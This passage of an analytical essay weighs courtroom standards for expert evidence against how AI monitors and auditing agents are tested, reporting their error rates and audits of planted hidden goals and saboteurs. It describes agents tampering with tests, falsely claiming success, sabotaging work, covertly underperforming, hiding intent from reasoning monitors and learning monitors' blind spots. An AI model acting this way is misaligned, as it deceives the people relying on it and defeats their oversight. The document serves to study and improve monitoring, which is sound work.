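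Firearms examiners defend the lowest figure by arguing that "inconclusive" is sometimes the right answer, since a damaged bullet may not carry enough marks for anyone to decide. Dror and Scurich, two psychologists, replied in 2020 that it can also be a wrong answer, when the marks are good enough and the examiner fails to use them. They pointed out that examiners who know they are being tested can protect their scores by answering "inconclusive" on hard items. If the same examiners reach conclusions more readily in real cases, the study will understate their errors.

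Neither side's formula settles how to count inconclusive answers, because nobody has an independent measure of which bullets were really undecidable. The practical solution is to publish the whole table, as the fingerprint researchers did. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises the false-positive rate only from 0.15% to 0.17% for fingerprints, but nearly triples it for bullets.

AI systems can also withhold a definite answer, like Rowstron's auditor, which may answer "unsure". A developer that reports only how often its monitor's definite answers were right could improve that figure by making the monitor give fewer definite answers.

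### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap if a party offers an AI's conclusion without an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives a more likely example from the committee's materials, in which an AI report in a malpractice suit concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

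The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wanted to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 in this way. In May 2025 it voted 8–1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The text was released that August. Its opening, quoted in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), covers "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

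The committee had 59 written comments by the deadline in February 2026. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Some supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 feared that parties would use AI to get around the safeguards for human experts. The American College of Trial Lawyers took this position, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. Grimm and Grossman (2026) thought the rule would help and wrote to the committee because they had seen so many negative comments.

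According to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant, arguing that the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Those rules do when an expert presents the analysis, but the new rule was for cases where no expert does. Roth, the evidence scholar who has argued for testing machines' credibility, told the committee that a judge can currently admit a program's analytical conclusion through an ordinary witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

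Another objection, raised in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), was that the rule would probably backfire by encouraging parties to offer unreliable evidence. Others read the text as letting parties avoid calling live experts, since it described how to get AI evidence admitted without one. This was a fair reading, and the committee changed the text in response.

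Critics also disliked borrowing the requirements from Rule 702. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) complained that readers would have to translate vocabulary meant for human experts into terms that fit algorithms. Uslaner (2026) noted that a rule too close to existing ones might miss problems specific to AI. The committee kept the requirements because AI evidence often comes with expert testimony, which separate standards would subject to two tests at once.

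Becker's *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) rejected the rule's premise, arguing that AI outputs are not testimony and express no human opinion. But jurors have to trust an AI's diagnosis much as they would a doctor's, so this objection matters less than it may seem.

The Justice Department said it would rather have no Rule 707, because the problem had yet to appear in court and judges could already demand an expert when needed. Nicole Owens, speaking for the federal public defenders, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She said that a plain copy of a phone's data, made with a tool called Cellebrite, may need no expert. But if someone feeds that copy into an AI tool to infer who was working with whom, the result is an opinion and should have to meet the test for opinions.

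### The May 2026 redraft

In May 2026 the committee considered three revised versions. The first required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable, and the third also required an expert at trial, so that the other side could cross-examine someone. Members preferred a middle version, which ordinarily requires the party to provide an expert who explains how the system reliably produced the evidence. The court can accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances", and the main example is convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

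The redraft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" so that it does not cover emails and faxes. It drops the exemption for simple instruments and instead exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side.

The draft note accompanying the rule is more useful to AI developers than the rule itself. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, and whether people independent of its developer have had access to it and evaluated it. They should also consider which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the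 method to be reliable. The party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by producing studies that show few errors. PCAST applied the same reasoning to fingerprint examiners, who also cannot fully explain their judgements.

No version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is in force. The advisory committee postponed the redraft to a symposium in October 2026, which was to examine whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. In May, any version was already more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Bellin treats the original proposal as dead in an abstract that Solum posted on the day of the symposium, and suggests extending the hearsay rule to AI statements instead. Law360 also reported that officials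 were moving closer to shelving the AI project.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario may adopt rules on AI-generated evidence sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules for civil cases that a committee under Justice Peter Lauwers has submitted to the province's attorney general. Revised text was due in November.

When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court may require the party to identify the system, training data, inputs and prompts, and to support its claim that the output is valid and reliable. If the party conceals the use of AI and this is later discovered, the court presumes the evidence inadmissible.

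Lawyers worried that their prompts would reveal their strategy. The draft therefore leaves disclosure to the judge, who may refuse to admit the evidence if the party keeps its prompts secret. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity, or her *lack* of productivity, with that of her colleagues. The second question is likely to produce a less flattering answer.

A monitor's instructions could slant its report in the same way. For example, the instruction "Find where this agent cheated" presupposes that it did. An operator has a legitimate reason not to publish these instructions, since an agent that had read them might learn to evade the monitor, but the operator could still show them to a customer who will rely on the report.

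### What a monitor's operator would have to show

If the engineer in the payment case applied Rule 702 to the monitor's conclusion that the agent had misled the company, the burden of proof would be on the operator, or whoever else wanted her to act on the report.

She would first ask for validation on cases like hers. Results from short exercises with obvious cheating planted by researchers would be weak evidence of how the monitor performs on a day-long repair of payment software, where one of the software's tests might be obsolete. Carlson had the same difficulty in *Kumho Tire*, because his way of examining tyres might have been adequate for some of them, but he could not show that it worked on an old, bald and punctured one. The operator should validate the monitor on long sessions from similar software, including ones where an agent changed a test for a good reason.

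The operator should then give the error rates for the exact version of the monitor that wrote the report. The engineer needs the rates of false alarms and misses, the number of test cases used to measure each, and the number of times the monitor was unsure. If the operator found no false alarms in 50 innocent sessions, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%.

A stated method is harder to provide, because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches a judgement. The operator can still state the procedure around the model, including its instructions, the records it receives, what counts as altering a test or misleading a customer, and how certain it must be before it raises an alarm. Without such definitions, the error rates would mean little, because two people marking the monitor's answers might disagree about which were wrong.

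Finally, the operator would have to show that the monitor followed the method in this case. Secure hardware can prove which model ran and with what instructions, but not that the model took account of the whole transcript. If the report quoted the commands it relies on and listed the files the monitor opened, the engineer could check at least the main steps herself.

She can still use a report that fails this test. Police may follow up an anonymous tip that no court would admit, because they use it only to decide where to look. Similarly, an unvalidated monitor's alarm can be a good reason to open the test file. The four requirements matter when she wants to act on the alarm without checking it, or when she treats the lack of an alarm as proof that nothing happened.

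Monitors are easier to test than fingerprint examiners because an operator can mix thousands of known cases into a monitor's normal work with little effort. The Houston laboratory does this on a much smaller scale. A capable model may recognise some of the cases as tests, however. Fingerprints do not change in response to published studies, and the two fingerprint studies found similar accuracy more than a decade apart. Developers, by contrast, replace both agents and monitors within months, and an agent may learn to write transcripts that its monitor does not flag. The operator would therefore have to repeat the validation whenever either system changed, and keep some of the test cases secret.

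## How often AI monitors and auditing agents are wrong

If an operator tells the engineer in the payment case that its monitor is "95% accurate", she still can't judge how far to believe an alert. She needs the monitor's hit rate (the share of real cases it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of innocent cases it flags), and the base rate (how common real cases are among everything the monitor reads).

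### What an alert is worth

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and 1 action in 10,000 is bad. A million actions include 100 bad ones, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent actions, which adds 9,999 false alerts. So only 95 of its 10,094 alerts, about 0.9%, are right. Someone who hears that the monitor has a 1% false alarm rate can easily conclude that 99% of its alerts are right. Lawyers call the same mistake in criminal trials the prosecutor's fallacy.

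The likelihood ratio measures the strength of an alert separately from the base rate. It is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. Multiplying the odds before the alert by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that an action was bad start at 1 to 9,999, and an alert raises them to 95 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 105. A clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.99, so it makes a bad action about 20 times less likely.

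These alerts are still useful for deciding where to look, because someone who checks 10,094 actions instead of a million will find 95 of the 100 bad ones. Suspending an agent on every alert would be a mistake 99 times out of 100. But if the engineer already had reason to think there was a 50% chance that the agent had tampered with the test, the same alert would raise the odds to 95 to 1, as long as it wasn't based on the same fact that made her suspicious.

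Researchers can make a monitor look good by testing it where misconduct is common. *StepShield* (2026) reports that an AI judge caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and flagged 5.6% of innocent ones. Since 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were right. *StepShield* calls this base rate realistic, but if 1 run in 10,000 were rogue, only 0.17% of the same judge's alerts would be right. A simpler guard that searched for suspicious patterns caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the innocent ones. Its likelihood ratio was 1.1, so an alert barely raised the odds that a run was rogue.

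*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that false alarms also make people less willing to respond to later alerts. It adds that the innocent sessions a monitor flags may differ from the innocent ones it passes. An operator therefore can't learn much about the monitor's false alarms from the sessions it passed, so someone has to review a sample of the alerts.

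### Monitors that read actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives unusually detailed error rates for a monitor in everyday use. The monitor approves or blocks the commands of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the monitor towards approval. A fast filter that errs towards blocking runs first, and a slower check reasons through whatever the filter flags.

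The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". Because that figure comes from only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The payment case also involves a question of consent.

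However, this monitor would never have checked the agent's edit to the test file. Claude Code allows changes to files inside the project without running the monitor, since users can review them later through version control. An operator's error rates don't cover actions that bypass the monitor, so the engineer should ask which actions those are.

The same monitor did far worse in an outside test of ambiguous requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which used 128 scenarios, such as a vague request to clean up old branches of a project. Of 253 actions, the system let through 115 of the 142 dangerous ones (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, so it was about as likely to block a safe action as a dangerous one. Another Claude model labelled the actions as safe or dangerous, with some human checking, and many of them never reached the monitor.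 Even so, the gap between this miss rate and the earlier 17% shows how much the rate depends on the choice of cases.

The table compares these results with the FBI study of fingerprint examiners, counting an identification as an alert. The last column assumes that 1 case in 10,000 is bad. The tests differed in difficulty, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Who or what raised the alert | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Alerts that would be right |
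|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge in *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 0.17% |
| Pattern-based guard in *StepShield* | 86% | 78% | 1.1 | 0.01% |
| Claude Code's monitor, real cases | 83% | 0.4% | about 210 | 2% |
| Claude Code's monitor, ambiguous requests | 19% | 19.8% | 0.96 | 0.01% |
| Fingerprint examiners, 2011 | 61% | 0.15% | about 420 | 4% |

Even the fingerprint examiners' matches would mostly be wrong at this base rate. Police usually avoid the problem by comparing prints from people they already suspect, though they lose some of that advantage when they search a database of millions.

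False claims of success, like the agent's closing message in the payment case, can be harder for AI judges to catch than dangerous commands. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested detectors on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Each detector flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. The best AI judge found 13% of the false successes, when flagging runs at random would have found 10%. A small statistical program that mostly counted words found 72%, although half the runs it flagged were not false successes. The program may have partly learned the quirks of this one benchmark. But it took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge, so an operator could reasonably run both.

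### Monitors that read reasoning text

A model's reasoning text can reveal an intention that its commands leave unclear. OpenAI reported in 2025 that one language model could effectively flag cheating by reading another's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from material such as its reasoning. The model must include the relevant information in that material, and the monitor must be able to understand it.

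OpenAI scores monitorability with g-mean². In its simplest form, this is the hit rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases the monitor doesn't flag, so a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitor that was right in 0.9% of its alerts would score 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94. The score helps compare models, but it leaves out the base rate, so the engineer can't use it to decide how to respond to an alert.

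The score can also be misleading when it is based on too few samples. In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers give a model the same problem 30 times with a hint and 30 times without, then check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning when the hint changed the answer. Sometimes the answers differ only by chance, so the reasoning contains nothing for the monitor to find, but this still counts as a miss. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to choose problems on which the hint had a clear effect, and the rest to calculate the score. An apparent fall in monitorability during one training run turned out to be this kind of noise.

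An average over many models can hide differences that matter to a customer. *A False Average* (2026) applied one alarm threshold to several models' reasoning and found a false-alarm rate of 8% for two of them and 26% for GPT-5.4. It also found that reading the reasoning was rarely necessary, since a monitor given only the commands caught 126 of 127 cheating solutions. Under a stricter definition of when commands reveal cheating, 16 of the 127 looked like ordinary engineering, too few to estimate how often a monitor would catch such cases from the reasoning.

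Using a more capable monitor doesn't help much if the reasoning lacks the relevant information. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined models whose training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. The monitor's worst failures were missed cases of cheating in which the model's reasoning looked consistent with what the developer wanted. Replacing a weak monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised two versions of the monitorability score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. When a monitor that reads reasoning flags nothing, this is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat than the monitor's general ability might suggest.

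### Auditing agents and planted flaws

Researchers can test an auditing agent by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the agent finds it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes an agent that looked for a secret goal in a model trained to have one. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early theory. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They had used this model while developing the agent, which may have raised both figures. Three of four human teams had found the goal in a blind contest that Anthropic ran earlier.

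Anthropic built two other agents with narrower jobs. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of attempts its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to identify them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess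 was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue. Across all the tools, its success rate averaged 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from examples instead of written descriptions and had received the more effective of two kinds of training not to confess.

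One of the planted behaviours resembles the payment case. When the model is given an impossible programming problem, it writes code that produces the expected answers to particular tests, then presents it as a complete solution. A tool for examining the model's internal workings identified features connected with the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and didn't find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to work out the right theory from a good clue, and that misleading clues could distract them from questions that would have worked.

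Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate and does not penalise an agent for accusing a model with no planted behaviour. The results are useful for comparing tools, but they don't show how likely an auditing agent's accusation is to be true. The planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves traces inside a model. However, a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

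In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and also included two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

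The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the agent summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other odd behaviour. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a saboteur refused an employee's unauthorised request to release a model, but in its reasoning it described a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test. A manager who read only the agent's summary of that saboteur could have approved it.

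Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate. Catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 37%. One of the two supposedly harmless models also gave a clearly false report when the audit had it act as a monitor. The researchers considered this the most notable misconduct by either harmless model, though the auditor still judged the model more likely harmless than not.

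### Right conclusions from the wrong evidence

An audit report can reach the right conclusion without the evidence to support it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this in an experiment. White-box evidence is information from inside a model, such as labels for the concepts that seem active when it reads a text. Yoo had an AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, identify the main issues in 60 passages from laws and policies and cite evidence for its findings. The auditor wrote a report on each passage under each of ten conditions, for a total of 600 reports.

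In one condition, the white-box evidence came from a different passage, and nobody told the auditor. It cited this irrelevant evidence almost as often as it cited evidence from the right passage. Its reports averaged 9.65 citations, compared with 10.13 when the white-box evidence matched the passage and 3.87 when the auditor received only notes on the text. Human reviewers used reference answers they had written in advance to score the reports from 1 to 5 for correctness and for misuse of evidence. Of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 on both, meaning they were largely right about the policy but relied on another case's evidence. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

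The auditor could get the policy right because it also had the passage, so its white-box citations contributed little. Annie Dookhan's drug certificates had a similar defect, since one that identified the drug correctly could still describe a test she had not done. In the payment case, a monitor could correctly report that the agent had disabled a test while citing a command from another customer's session. An engineer who checked only the conclusion would come to trust the citations, and the next report might cite equally irrelevant evidence for a false accusation.

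Yoo's results don't give an error rate for today's monitors. The auditor and the model it examined were small, the documents were policies instead of transcripts, and Yoo did not test whether the reports would fool people. But an operator could easily copy the design by occasionally giving its monitor the wrong supporting records and counting how many reports flag the error. Yoo also found that real white-box evidence made reports slightly more useful when the auditor also had notes on the passage, though misuse of evidence rose even then.

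### Measured against the four demands

In summary, the previous section's requirements for expert evidence are tests on realistic cases, known error rates, a stated method, and faithful application of that method. AI researchers come closest to meeting the requirement for a stated method. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and agent, and Anthropic lets users read its monitor's default rules. Human experts rarely describe their procedure in such detail.

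Anthropic's 52 real cases are better evidence of everyday performance than thousands of staged ones, but real cases are harder to collect because misconduct is rare and someone has to notice it before it can enter a test. The test therefore leaves out any misconduct that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher. Planting flaws avoids this problem because researchers know where every flaw is, but nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones. An operator should report separate results for real cases and planted flaws.

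Researchers have measured error rates for several monitors, at least on particular sets of cases. For auditing agents, they usually report only how often the agent finds a flaw. To measure how often it flags a harmless model as flawed, they would need to test it on many more harmless models than the two in Treutlein and colleagues' audit.

The evidence is weakest on whether monitors apply their instructions faithfully. Yoo's auditor had instructions to cite only evidence that directly supported a finding, and Anthropic's monitor sometimes misapplied its rules about consent. *DA-RAC* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI judge's accuracy fell from 70% to 52% when its instructions included irrelevant examples. That test had only 50 items, and a newer model did slightly better with irrelevant examples than with none. Still, an operator who adds examples to a monitor's instructions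 should measure its error rates again.

### Why a measured rate expires

An operator has to test a monitor again whenever a developer replaces the monitor or the agents it reads. OpenAI's models became an example of why in 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Its researchers found that models struggled to control their reasoning text even when told that someone was monitoring it, and concluded that models' ability to control it was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

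In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of how well the model controls its reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the misconduct. OpenAI stresses that such results come mainly from tests where it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall.

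The change also makes the number of flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. This could happen if Astra misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved as often as Sol but was half as likely to be caught. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, and its monitors check actions as well as reasoning. Better behaviour therefore probably explains at least part of the difference, but the flags alone can't show how much.

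Outsiders know about this decline because OpenAI published it. In April, Guan and colleagues had promised to report monitorability in the system cards for OpenAI's new reasoning models, as long as the company relied on this kind of monitoring. Delaney, Guest and Araujo recommend in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that all developers do the same. They also warn that competition could push developers towards models that don't reason in human language, which would make past error rates for reasoning monitors irrelevant.

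An agent can also adapt to its monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared real monitors with simulated ones that made random errors, using both to penalise cheating during training. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of cheating repeatedly, so training can steer the model towards them, whereas random errors give the model no such pattern to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its performance afterwards. Agents in ordinary use don't receive these penalties directly, but a developer that trains its next model on flagged transcripts may create similar pressure.

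A validation result can be misleading if the model recognises the test, because good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs of one important test. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably be unable to catch the model covertly underperforming, and a warning that misaligned models could therefore distort the monitorability tests. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

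A monitor's report should therefore state which versions of the monitor and the agent the operator tested, and when. If the agent has changed since then, the engineer can treat the old rates as a rough guide to where the monitor might help, but she shouldn't multiply her odds by the old likelihood ratio.

### The comparison with human experts

Supporters of AI monitors can argue that courts have long admitted human experts without knowing how often they were wrong, so it is unfair to demand more of a machine. The premise is largely true, as the history of bite-mark evidence shows. People also check AI agents badly when they have to do it all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.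 Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

One reply is that courts were too lenient with human experts, as PCAST's review of forensic science suggests. Admitting untested AI monitors because judges once admitted untested bite-mark experts would repeat the mistake.

Another reply is that Anthropic's testers are a poor stand-in for experts. They were clicking through requests on a project that wasn't theirs, whereas an expert witness may spend days on one case. A careful person can still find what an AI misses, as Bowman did with the two saboteurs the agent's summary overlooked. The study also measured only how often dangerous commands were stopped, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, still recommends that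 people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

Courts also have other protections against a mistaken expert, such as cross-examination and the threat of prosecution if she lies. Monitors may have no equivalent, and without one, trust in a monitor has to depend more on its error rate. Operators also have less excuse for not knowing that rate, since monitors are much easier to test than people.

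The argument succeeds against anyone who would reject a monitor merely because it makes mistakes. If the alternative is a tired person who approves nearly everything, a monitor that misses 11% of dangerous commands is a large improvement. But Anthropic could show this only by measuring both on the same commands. The study supports using a monitor only when the operator has measured its error rate and found it lower than the alternative's.

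## Independence, and agreement between several monitors

An operator whose monitor makes too many mistakes can run a second one. In the payment software case, the operator might tell the engineer that both monitors concluded the agent had misled the company. How much more she should believe the accusation depends on who built and paid for the monitors, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

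The word "independent" covers several qualities. A witness is independent of a party if she has no family ties to it, doesn't rely on it for money, and doesn't take its orders. She is impartial if she treats both sides alike, and a witness with no ties to either side may still favor one. Two witnesses have independent errors if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

The arrest of Brandon Mayfield in 2004 shows that examiners from separate organisations can make the same mistake. After bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. Three FBI examiners matched it to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A court then appointed an examiner from outside the FBI, who agreed with them. The Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man instead, and the FBI apologised. The outside examiner was independent of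 the FBI, but he compared the same two prints, which the Justice Department's inspector general found were unusually similar, so the resemblance that misled the FBI examiners could mislead him too.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

German law bars notaries from acting in their own affairs or in those of a spouse, parent, child, sibling, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew. The ban also covers some in-laws and any company in which the notary holds more than 5% of the votes. The consequences of a breach are most severe for the closest ties. If the notary's child is a party to a contract, the notarisation is void even if it is entirely accurate, whereas if the party is her nephew, it is void only to the extent that the contract is meant to give him a legal advantage.

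American rules are looser. Florida bars a notary from notarising a signature if she has a financial interest in the transaction, but working for one of the parties doesn't count as a financial interest if she gets only her salary and the usual fee. Rules like this let mortgage companies have their own employees notarise foreclosure affidavits.

Expert witnesses usually work for one side, and English law accepts this. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay her. In *Toth v Jarman* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify an expert, although the party calling her should disclose it. With notaries, there is only one, and the certificate binds the judge. Courts can be more lenient with experts because a judge may discount an expert's opinion and the other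 side can call its own expert.

Auditors of company accounts are in the most awkward position, because they report to investors on the company that pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It also required an audit's lead partner to step down after five years, and a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, to choose the auditor.

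### Experts who knew who was paying

A duty to the court protects against bias only if experts can follow it. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), by Daniel Murrie and colleagues, tested this on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers trained the experts to use two standard instruments for assessing sex offenders. About three weeks later, the experts returned for what they thought was paid work on a real case. A retired lawyer met each expert for 15 minutes, telling half that he represented the prosecution and half that he represented the defence. The experts then all scored the same three main files.

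One instrument was a psychopathy checklist with a maximum score of 40. On average, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored each offender about three points higher on it than those who thought they were working for the defence. Across the study, effect sizes (*d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group) reached 0.85. At that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, whereas ordinary disagreement would have produced such a gap in fewer than 3%.

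The effect was weaker on the second instrument, the Static-99, which Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgement. By analogy, a biased monitor would be more likely to misreport whether an agent meant to deceive than whether a file changed.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias. Those who did may not have noticed it. When Murrie's team later asked experts who was most vulnerable to the bias, those in public service named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

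Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 people with training in credibility assessment reviewed a child abuse case for the defence, the child's side or the court. The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but the defence group put more emphasis on evidence against the child's account than the group on the child's side did. Asking participants to compare rival explanations in a structured table didn't help. More than half of the participants were students, so experienced experts might have behaved differently. Still, a report's conclusion can be fair even when its evidence is selective, which is a problem for an engineer who plans to check only the commands that a monitor quotes.

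Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Most (68%) would take a capital case from any of the three parties that might hire them: the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for any of the three. None would work only for the prosecution. The evidence a court hears can therefore lean one way even if each expert is sincere. An operator could create the same problem with AI by trying ten monitors and keeping the one that raised the fewest alarms.

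### When two AI systems are related

Notary law can use family ties by blood or marriage to judge independence because people can look these ties up and because relatives usually care about each other's finances. An AI monitor and the agent it checks can be related in at least four ways.

The monitor and the agent may have the same weights, in which case the monitor is a copy of the agent with different instructions. This is the closest equivalent to a notary certifying her own contract. If training has given the agent a hidden goal, the monitor has it too.

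Two monitors may be different models from the same developer. Such models often share training methods and the developer's ideas about good conduct, and one may have been trained on the other's output. As monika_j and Hobbhahn observed, AI companies often build monitors from their own internal models, so this connection is common.

Two monitors from different developers may have learned from much the same text, since any developer can collect the same web pages. If that text contains a common misconception, both monitors may have picked it up.

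Finally, the same organisation may pay for both. The monitor gets no salary, so money influences it only through the people who choose the model, write its instructions, set the alarm threshold and can replace it if it embarrasses them.

A rule against "related" monitors would have to specify which ties it bans. Shared weights matter most for favouritism or a common hidden goal, shared training data matters for shared mistakes, and a shared funder matters for pressure to keep quiet.

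### How models judge their own work

A coding agent often writes a change and then reviews it in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this affects the review in ten models. In the baseline, they showed a model an action in a new conversation, as material supplied by a user. In the other versions, they presented the same action as something the model itself had just done, either earlier in the same reply or in its previous turn.

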